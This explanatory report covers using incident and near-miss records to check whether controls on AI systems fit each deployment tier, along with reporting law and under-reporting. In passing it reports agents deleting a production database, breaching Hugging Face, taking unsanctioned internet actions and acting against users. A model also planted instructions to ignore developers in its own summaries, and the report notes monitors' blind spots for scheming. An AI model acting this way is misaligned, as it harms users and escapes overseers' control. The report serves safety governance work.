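# Using incident and near-miss reports to judge whether AI controls fit each deployment tier

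## What deployment tiers, controls, incidents and near misses are

Organisations that build or use AI systems seldom apply the same precautions to all of them. A company may let an assistant that suggests wording run with little supervision, yet require a person to approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, such as editing files or sending messages. Organisations usually sort their systems into a few groups and set precautions for each group. They do much of this sorting before a system has done any real work, so they have to judge what could go wrong. They can later check that judgement against records of what did go wrong and what nearly did.

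A deployment tier is a group of AI uses or settings that receive the same controls because someone has judged their risks similar. A control is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, such as an access limit, human approval or a monitor. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks or certain biology topics, an older and less capable model answers instead. The classifiers are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of the requests they catch are harmless.

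In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers by expected harm, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. They also want developers to decide how to respond to each tier before anyone knows which systems will fall into it. On this definition, a tier placement is a forecast, and it can overestimate the expected harm as easily as underestimate it.

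### Tiers by consequence of use

There are two common ways to draw the lines. One looks at what would follow if the system failed at the job it has.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scheme of this kind for agents that organisations build for themselves. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Reversibility scores 1 if people can fully undo the agent's actions and 3 if the effects are irreversible or cascade. Other dimensions include the sensitivity of the data, the number of people a failure could reach and the agent's authority to act. An agent goes in tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous, meaning the user can only watch. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in tier 2, and one that scores 1 throughout goes in tier 1. The scheme also uses an average score with a cut-off of 1.5,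 but an agent can't average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on some dimension, so the highest score alone determines the tier, apart from an adjustment for autonomy in borderline cases.

Controls are stricter at higher tiers. Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval.

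Liu and colleagues assign each agent's tier by its highest score so that averaging doesn't obscure a dangerous property. This is sensibly cautious, but it makes the top tier a mixed group. They score typical examples of seven types of agent and place four in tier 3, three in tier 2 and none in tier 1. A decision-support tool that only gives advice but reads regulated data averages 1.42, yet it shares tier 3 with fully autonomous agents that average 2.33. A single figure for how often things go wrong in tier 3 would blend the two. The scores also depend on the scorer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a purchasing and payments agent gets the lowest mark for authority to act, although the rubric gives the highest mark to full authority to execute transactions. An agent with that authority would belong in tier 3, not in tier 2, where they place the example.

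The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, works on the same principle with four levels. As the European Commission sets them out, the law:

- bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring;
- places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or scores exams;
- requires disclosure for some other uses, so that people know they are talking to a chatbot;
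- leaves minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters and AI in video games, without new rules.

The high-risk duties include activity logs and human oversight. They begin to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* makes explicit that the law sorts AI mainly by its use. The same language model could therefore fall under the minimal level when it filters spam and under the high level when it ranks applicants.

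### Tiers by setting

The other approach is based on where the system is running and who can access it. An AI developer typically trains and evaluates a model, then lets its own staff use it, then releases it to selected outsiders, and finally makes it generally available. Each setting has its own controls. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers assess a system's tier repeatedly, from before training begins until after deployment.

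In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Fable 5, for general release, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The main control in the limited release is the choice of who gets access, while the general release relies mainly on classifiers. Moving from one setting to the other can therefore tighten some controls and loosen others.

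Internal use can be a separate tier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that works alone for long periods, then paused that access after unwanted behaviour. The company restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. The tier stayed the same while its controls changed.

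An incident in an evaluation gives different information about controls from one in real use, because a tester may give a model unusual freedom or an unusually tempting task. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents (most of them, METR believes, from real use) and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR leaves out evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which partly reduces this difference.

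An organisation can use both approaches, and a large developer probably has to. If each record is labelled with both the use and the setting, a reviewer can group the same events by either one.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The founder of PocketOS, a small software company, told Live Science that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's online AI incident monitor records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

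A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a control or chance stopped it. *The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026) retells a CNN report about an intelligence document claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The document circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that a chatbot had produced the document and that it was wrong. According to Churchill, the process had no step for testing the claim before people acted on it. If so, the military avoided harm more through luck than through a control, but the event still counts as a near miss.

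Sources disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators and databases draw on. In its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as "AI hazards", meaning anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, which they say fits usage in safety science. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm" events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reviewed these and other definitions and found that the disagreement remains unresolved, with policy bodies mostly limiting incidents to actual harm. Legal reporting duties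 also differ on whether near misses count.

In this report, an "incident" must involve harm, as it must for the OECD. Unauthorised access to someone's systems counts as harm, even if the agent took nothing and broke nothing. "Near miss" is a separate category, and "event" covers both. Counting the two separately helps show the effect of a control. Suppose a company adds an approval step to an agent that keeps making the same mistakes. The approver now stops most of them, so mistakes that would have caused incidents become near misses. Separate counts would show incidents falling and near misses rising, but a combined count would stay flat, as if the new step had achieved nothing.

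A near miss also differs from a hazard in that it requires an event. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw in a system, the exposure of that flaw to the outside world, and the event that may follow. A weakness in a coding assistant that would let an attacker run commands is a hazard. If an attacker tries to exploit it and a permission check blocks the command, that is a near miss. The OECD's term "AI hazard" covers both, so a count of AI hazards would mix events with cases where nothing happened.

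### Comparing events across tiers

The central idea is to compare event rates across tiers and check whether each tier's controls are proportionate to the harm they prevent. An event rate is the number of events divided by the amount of activity, such as events per 100,000 tasks. Controls are proportionate when the same small increase in resources would prevent about the same amount of harm in every tier. If another hour of human review would prevent far more harm among agents that move money than among agents that draft memos, the organisation should shift review time from memos to money transfers. Event rates need not be equal, because a tier where a mistake wastes a few minutes can reasonably have a much higher rate than one where a mistake empties a bank account.

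Aviation, nuclear power and medicine learned from event reports long before AI developers tried to. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect reports of accidents and near misses and study them individually and in aggregate. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for near misses in AI.

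The comparison needs a tier label on every event, a measure of exposure, and an estimate of the recorded share.

An event's tier label has to reflect what the system could do when the event happened. The OECD says the PocketOS agent was working on a routine task, so a reviewer who considered only the task might have classified the deletion as low risk. Liu and colleagues would expect a coding assistant with access to production systems to be in tier 3, whatever its task.

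Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, measured in units such as tasks, actions, hours or miles. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) summarises a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents attempted one hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The exposure is 122 runs, so the rate is about 8%. METR's 44 cases have no exposure figure, so they show what agents have done but can't be used to calculate how often agents do it.

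*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses a closely related method but doesn't account for exposure, the amount of AI use behind the incidents. It draws on 480 AI incidents to propose three tiers of oversight, guided by how the rate of non-compliance with governance rules varies between types of risk. For instance, safety failures get continuous assessment and quarterly outside audits, while low-risk problems get a quarterly assessment. The rates describe how organisations behaved only in cases where something had already gone wrong, so they don't show whether one type of use goes wrong more often than another.

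The recorded share is the fraction of events that someone found and recorded. It can be small even when the observer is careful. METR found more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating, but its catalogue includes only the 18 evaluation cases it considered most interesting. METR also warns that companies may have missed, or kept to themselves, much more severe incidents. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation reporting captures 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. If the recorded share differs between tiers, a difference in recorded event rates may reflect only how hard people looked.

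### A firm with three tiers

The running example is an invented firm that uses AI agents in its own offices and sorts them by the consequences of their work.

| Tier | What the agents do | A near miss | An incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Draft text for staff | A draft letter quotes the wrong fee, and an employee corrects it | The employee sends the letter, and a customer overpays |
| Middle | Edit internal records | An agent tries to replace a supplier's bank details, and a validation check rejects the edit | The edit goes through, and a payment reaches the wrong account |
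| High | Act on customer accounts with human approval | An agent proposes to close the wrong account, and the approver refuses | The approver agrees, and a customer loses access |

The high tier has the heaviest control, which also produces records. When an approver refuses an action, the approval system can log the refusal automatically, but an employee who finds a bad sentence in a draft usually fixes it without recording the mistake. The firm's records could therefore show many near misses in the high tier and hardly any in the low tier, even if the low tier's drafting agents make mistakes far more often.

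## Deciding which events to record and how to grade them

Before the hypothetical firm compares its three tiers, it needs one rule for what to log, applied the same way in each. Incidents are fairly easy to define because someone has been harmed, but near misses are harder because they depend on what would have happened otherwise.

### A near-miss test for every tier

Definitions of a near miss, including Wei and Heim's, usually cover events that "could have" caused harm, but they don't limit how much else would have had to go wrong. One employee might log every misspelt name because it could in theory send a payment astray, while another might log only the payments that a colleague stopped at the last moment.

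Under a tighter test, an event is a near miss if one more failed control would have led to harm. To apply it, a reviewer identifies the control that stopped the event and judges whether harm would have followed if that control had failed and everything else had stayed the same.

Suppose a validation check stops the middle-tier agent from replacing a supplier's bank details. If the firm pays suppliers automatically from the stored details, the event is a near miss, because money would have gone to the wrong account if the check had failed. If the finance team also phones suppliers to confirm any new details, the event doesn't count as a near miss, because two controls would have had to fail. In the low tier, the control is the employee who reads the draft. A wrong fee that the employee corrects is a near miss because the customer would have overpaid, but a clumsy sentence is not.

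Sometimes luck prevents the harm. For example, a letter with the wrong fee goes out, but the customer happens to lose it. The reviewer then considers what would have happened with ordinary luck, counts the event as a near miss and records that no control worked.

The test measures how close events come to harm, not how often agents make mistakes. If the firm introduces the phone call to suppliers, the middle tier's near misses will fall even though its agents make the same errors as before. To tell whether the agents have improved or only the defences have, the firm can keep a separate log of mistakes that one control caught while another could still have stopped them.

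Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. A closely averted incident meets their near-miss criterion if it has revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries. When they tried the framework on ten cases, it excluded an alleged ricin plot that they themselves label a near miss. That may be reasonable for international alerts, but a firm that used the same criterion would discard nearly everything it could learn from.

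A looser recording rule in one tier can make two similar tiers look different. Suppose the middle and high tiers each complete 10,000 tasks in a quarter, with 10 incidents and 30 true near misses apiece. The middle tier's staff apply the test and record 30 near misses. The high tier's staff count all 120 of the approvers' refusals, including 90 for harmless reasons such as a missing reference number or a duplicate request. The high tier now appears to have four times as many near misses. Its controls also seem better, because near misses make up 92% of its recorded events, against 75% in the middle tier. A manager might then restrict the high tier's agents or copy its approval step elsewhere without good evidence for either decision.

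The rule also has to define what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, since a recurring failure could count as one incident or many. In one incident reported by Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, a model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, so this could count as one event or 27.

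The simplest way to compare tiers is to count events in the same unit as exposure. If the firm measures exposure in tasks, it should count at most one event per task. An agent that retries a forbidden edit 40 times within one task then adds one event, while an agent that tries it once in each of 40 tasks adds 40. The firm can link those 40 records with a shared label for the cause, without merging them.

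### What a record should contain

The best public comparison for a firm's log is probably the Agent Incident Registry, which catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) built it because general incident databases don't consistently record details such as an agent's autonomy, its tools or whether a safeguard worked. They started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

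The table lists the fields a firm needs to compare tiers, with the nearest equivalent in the registry.

| Field | What it is for | Nearest equivalent in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Tier at the time | Groups events for comparison | Autonomy shown in the event |
| Model version | Separates the effect of a new model from that of a new control | Target and vendor |
| Task type | Lets a reviewer regroup events by use | Kind of system, such as a coding or browser agent |
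| Permissions held | Shows what the agent could have done | Tool access, unknown in all 487 records |
| Control that stopped the event or failed | Links the event to a particular control | Safeguard and whether it held, with no outcome in 390 records |
| How someone found it | Shows whether some tiers get closer scrutiny | Route to disclosure |
| Actual severity | Measures the harm done | Whether a real party suffered harm |
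| Worst credible severity | Measures the harm a control or luck prevented | No grade, only a "demonstrated" label |
| Dates of event and discovery | Match the event to the controls then in force, and show how long it went unnoticed | Date of disclosure, with varying precision |

The registry is weakest on permissions and controls, which matter most for judging whether controls fit a tier. Kumar and colleagues rely on public sources, which seldom give these details, and they warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. A firm can record these details much better for its own systems, provided it saves the agent's permissions automatically when the event happens. Someone may have changed the permissions by the time a reviewer checks a month later.

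The registry's autonomy label also differs from a tier label, because Kumar and colleagues code how independently an agent acted during the event, regardless of the most independence the product allows. A firm also needs to know what the agent was permitted to do. An agent with full access to customer accounts might make a mistake while only reading one, and a label based on that mistake would not show the risk that put the agent in the high tier.

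Omitting the field for how someone found an event can badly mislead reviewers. Among registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. Most of this gap came from how the events reached the public, but a reviewer without that field might conclude that autonomy makes events far more harmful. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from researchers who reported a flaw or demonstrated an attack, which rarely harms anyone. Among records of attacks and failures in actual use, 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous records involved harm. With so few assistant records left, the comparison can't show that autonomy makes no difference.

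When a source doesn't mention safeguards, Kumar and colleagues also record them as "unknown" rather than absent. A firm's form should likewise have separate entries for "no control acted" and "not known". Otherwise, a tier whose staff fill in forms hastily will seem to have no working controls.

### Grading actual and possible harm

Each event needs two grades on the same scale, one for the harm that occurred and one for the worst harm that was credible. The firm might use a scale like this:

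| Level | Money lost | Effect on a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff time only | Brief annoyance |
| 2 | Under £1,000 | A day's inconvenience |
| 3 | £1,000 to £50,000 | A week without a service |
| 4 | £50,000 to £1 million | Lasting hardship |
| 5 | Over £1 million | Death or serious injury |

In the earlier example of the rejected change to a supplier's bank details, a clerk spent ten minutes restoring the correct entry, so the actual severity is level 1. To grade the possible harm, the grader supposes that the validation check had failed. The firm pays this supplier £40,000 a month. Most suppliers would complain within two weeks of a missing payment, so the firm would lose £40,000, which is level 3. But if, in the firm's experience, about one supplier in five waits more than a month, a second payment could also go to the wrong account, and a loss of £80,000 is level 4.

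Whether level 4 is "credible" depends on a cut-off that the firm has to write down. If credible means at least a one-in-ten chance once the control has failed, two lost payments qualify, but three might not if only one supplier in fifty waits that long. The grader also leaves out harms that require a different mistake, such as an agent rewriting every supplier's details overnight. The grader then records an actual severity of 1 and a worst credible severity of 4.

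The firm needs both grades. If it recorded only actual harm, most near misses would score 1, and a tier with effective controls would look as if it had no risks to control. Recording only possible harm would make this event look the same as one in which the firm actually lost £80,000. Averaging the two grades to 2.5 would hide both how much harm occurred and how much was possible.

The grades for actual and potential harm can be far apart. Gomez and colleagues describe a platform for AI agents that exposed its database. They grade the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and the potential harm if someone had exploited the weakness at 4 (severe) to 5 (catastrophic).

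Grading possible harm takes judgement, and graders may imagine worse outcomes when they know an event comes from the high tier. One safeguard is to have a second person grade a sample without seeing the tier or the first grade. The registry's second reviewer could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report how often two people would agree independently. That figure would help a firm compare tiers, because a small gap in severity between tiers means little if two graders often differ by a whole level.

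Grading events individually can also miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues discuss sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. They suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. The firm's low tier could have a similar problem on a smaller scale if one wrong fee appeared in thousands of letters. Each overpayment would be level 2 at most, but the total could reach level 4. A reviewer can use the shared label for cause to add these up. EU rules already require financial firms to aggregate related technology incidents that have the same root cause.

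### What the law requires

The main reporting laws for advanced AI use much higher thresholds than a firm's log should. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise the rules for staff at AI companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues set out as one of four things:

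- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth trigger does not require confirmed harm. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

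New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition with a shorter reporting deadline, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

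| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

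Beyond a quick notification, the code requires developers to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures, and they must keep the documentation for at least five years. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act itself as requiring developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The European Commission has published a template for doing so.

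These duties can produce a detailed account of a serious event, but they produce very few records. A company could go for years without a reportable incident in any tier, and it would learn almost nothing about its controls by comparing tiers with no incidents. Nearly all near misses fall outside the triggers, so the records would also omit the cases in which a control worked. Many organisations have no duty under these rules. For example, the invented firm hasn't trained a model, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it, even if its agents lock out many customers.

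Even a break-in by AI agents can fall below a legal reporting threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. Although state officials said the breach fell below SB 53's threshold, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026).

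Some events don't fit neatly into the legal categories. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents filled a German wiki with their own content. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but this episode isn't clearly either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

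### Whether reporting near misses should be mandatory

After the Hugging Face breach, several groups called for broader rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the breach showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

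The most detailed proposal is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. It recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and including events in training, evaluation and internal use. It argues mainly that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary company disclosures. Existing laws can't be relied on to reveal such events. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and better ways to attribute an agent's actions to its operator. Hugging Face's breach shows why attribution matters, since the company disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible.

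The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, took a different position in May 2026, two months before the breach. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accepts that lesser events can matter for safety but says voluntary channels generally suit them better. The Forum has two main concerns. The first is that broad or vague reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and companies would interpret the terms differently, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. The second is that companies might share less with one another if anything they shared could trigger a legal duty.

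The concern about comparability is valid, as the firm's two definitions of a near miss showed, but a mandatory rule can address it by defining the term precisely. A voluntary scheme with a vague definition would produce equally inconsistent data. The Forum's own sharing agreement wouldn't provide the missing data, because it covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, not counts of events in each type of deployment.

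The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because a company that expects a penalty or a lawsuit has a reason to define near misses narrowly and write down little. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some protection for early and frank reports. Aviation offers a precedent, since international rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame basis, as Gomez and colleagues note. It is less clear that AI companies would trust such protection, and few countries offer a model to copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

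An organisation can log every event that passes the near-miss test and mark the few that the law requires it to report. It can do this before the dispute between GovAI and the Forum ends, because they disagree about what companies should have to tell outsiders, while comparing tiers depends on what a company records for itself.

OpenAI's disclosure procedure shows how a voluntary scheme can work. The company announced it on 16 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Fried and Sabin describe the steps. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

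- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it publishes within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** it takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves third parties.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure an event matters.

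The procedure covers much that the laws leave out, including behaviour during training that harmed no one. Its deadlines limit how long OpenAI can take to publish a case after someone flags it, but not how long an event can go unnoticed. The earliest of the six events dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the announcement. The tracks reflect how much investigation a case needs, not how severe it is, so a harmless but complicated case involving another company could take longer to appear than a serious one that OpenAI already understands.

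## Getting events reported and estimating how many are missed

The firm can only record the events it finds. To find them, it can draw on four sources, each with its own blind spots.

| Source | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | Mistakes that interrupt someone's work | Mistakes that nobody notices or that someone fixes in seconds |
| User complaints | Harm that reaches a customer | Near misses, and harm the customer hasn't noticed |
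| Automated monitors | Known warning signs, at any hour | New kinds of failure, and work outside the monitored systems |
| Later searches of stored logs | Old events that people recognise only in hindsight | Anything the logs don't contain |

These sources may overlap very little. *What can we learn about patient safety from information sources* (Hogan, Olsen and colleagues, 2008) compared seven sources in one English hospital over a year. More than a third of the incidents in the staff reporting database were medication errors or equipment problems. Patients' complaints were more often about communication and consent, while the hospital's administrative codes mainly recorded infections and problems with procedures. Of the 484 incidents in the staff database, 428 appeared in none of the other databases.

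Complaints can reveal harm that is hard to see in a log. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user reported that all the data had gone.

Many users never complain, so Sheahan also had AI models search stored conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the failures. More capable models were better judges, so a firm that keeps its logs can search them again later with better models and find events it missed. A search that starts from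 unhappy users will still tend to miss wrong answers that pleased the user.

The firm probably has some of this material already. According to an article from the AI Incident Database, companies collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws that work much like incident records, without calling them that. Someone at the firm could apply the near-miss test to each month's complaints.

Searches of old logs often begin after an event elsewhere shows people what to look for. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic, for example, searched its stored transcripts.

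### What OpenAI's monitoring figures show

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by staff testing it. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others that people might have missed.

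The figures show that moderate alerts were rare, at well under one in 10,000 sessions, and that the monitor added to what staff reported. They are weaker evidence about missed events. Employees tend to report what they can see, and those cases should also be the easiest for a monitor to find. A monitor could therefore flag every case that employees reported and still miss most of the subtle ones.

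The number of staff reports also matters. If employees had reported only 10 cases, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all 10. Flagging all of 100 reported cases would be much stronger evidence that the monitor misses few. An absence of top-level alerts could mean either that no behaviour at that level occurred or that the monitor can't detect it.

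Deliberate tests can be a better check because the testers know how many cases they planted and can calculate the fraction the monitor caught. A company can also replay real cases. Before restoring access to its long-running model in July, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources. A replay measures how well a monitor handles kinds of failure the company already knows about, so it can't show how many unknown kinds remain.

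### How much hospital reporting misses

Hospitals have tested their reporting systems more thoroughly, by having clinicians read patients' records and then checking whether anyone had reported the problems they found.

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, studied 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. Nurses screened the records for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors examined the records with at least one sign. Medical staff also read 10% of the records without any, to see what the screening had missed. Between them, record review and the reporting system identified 324 incidents, a term that in this study includes near misses:

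| Where the incident appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Record review only | 270 |
| Staff reports only | 21 |
| Both | 33 |

Staff had reported 54 of the 324 incidents, or 17%. Record review found all 136 known incidents that harmed a patient, but staff had reported only 6 of those, or 4%.

Voluntary reporting can miss most harmful events, even in hospitals with strong safety programmes or a high volume of reports. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined 795 records from three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Record review detected 354 harmful events, an automated check of discharge codes detected 35, and voluntary reports detected 4. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 randomly chosen records every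 month for four years at a Swedish university hospital and found 271 harmful events. Of these, 17 (6.3%) were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system, which received 24,834 reports over the same period.

Adding patients' reports may not help much either. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, looked for 498 harmful events from 14 Dutch hospitals in staff reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. Only 18 appeared in any of these sources, and just one appeared in both a staff report and a patient's complaint.

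Some events go unreported because staff don't think they are worth recording. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about 266 harm events that its own reviewers had identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, and in 18% the hospital didn't normally record such events. Hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe events than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* often attributes the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. A written near-miss test could help prevent such gaps.

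There are signs of progress, since HHS OIG had put the missed share at 86% in 2012. But hospitals don't always report events even when the law requires it. In the same sample, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported 5 of the 15 recorded events they were required to report to outside authorities.

The firm shouldn't use any of these percentages for its own tiers. Most of the studies measured harm, whereas Rutberg and colleagues think voluntary reports are better at revealing risks and near misses. AI agents can also leave a fuller record than hospital care does. If the firm logs every action, it can find a rejected edit to a supplier's bank details even if nobody reports it.

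### Why people stop reporting

Some people forget to report events. In *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008) asked five Dutch family doctors to log events for five months. None of the doctors feared that anyone would use the logs against them, but they still found it hard to remember to log events in a busy working day. The firm can reduce this problem with a report button that automatically fills in the task, the agent's permissions and the time.

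Blame is harder to fix. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals and compared one year's reporting rates with a staff survey. Reporting was lower where staff said their hospital punished people involved in incidents. It was higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told them what had changed as a result. These links were all weak (the strongest correlation was 0.26), and they don't prove that changing policy would increase reporting. But they fit the reasons Sari and colleagues list for under-reporting, which include fear of blame and a lack of feedback.

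Howell and colleagues also found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or patient satisfaction. They conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is, although the English regulator was already looking at them for that purpose.

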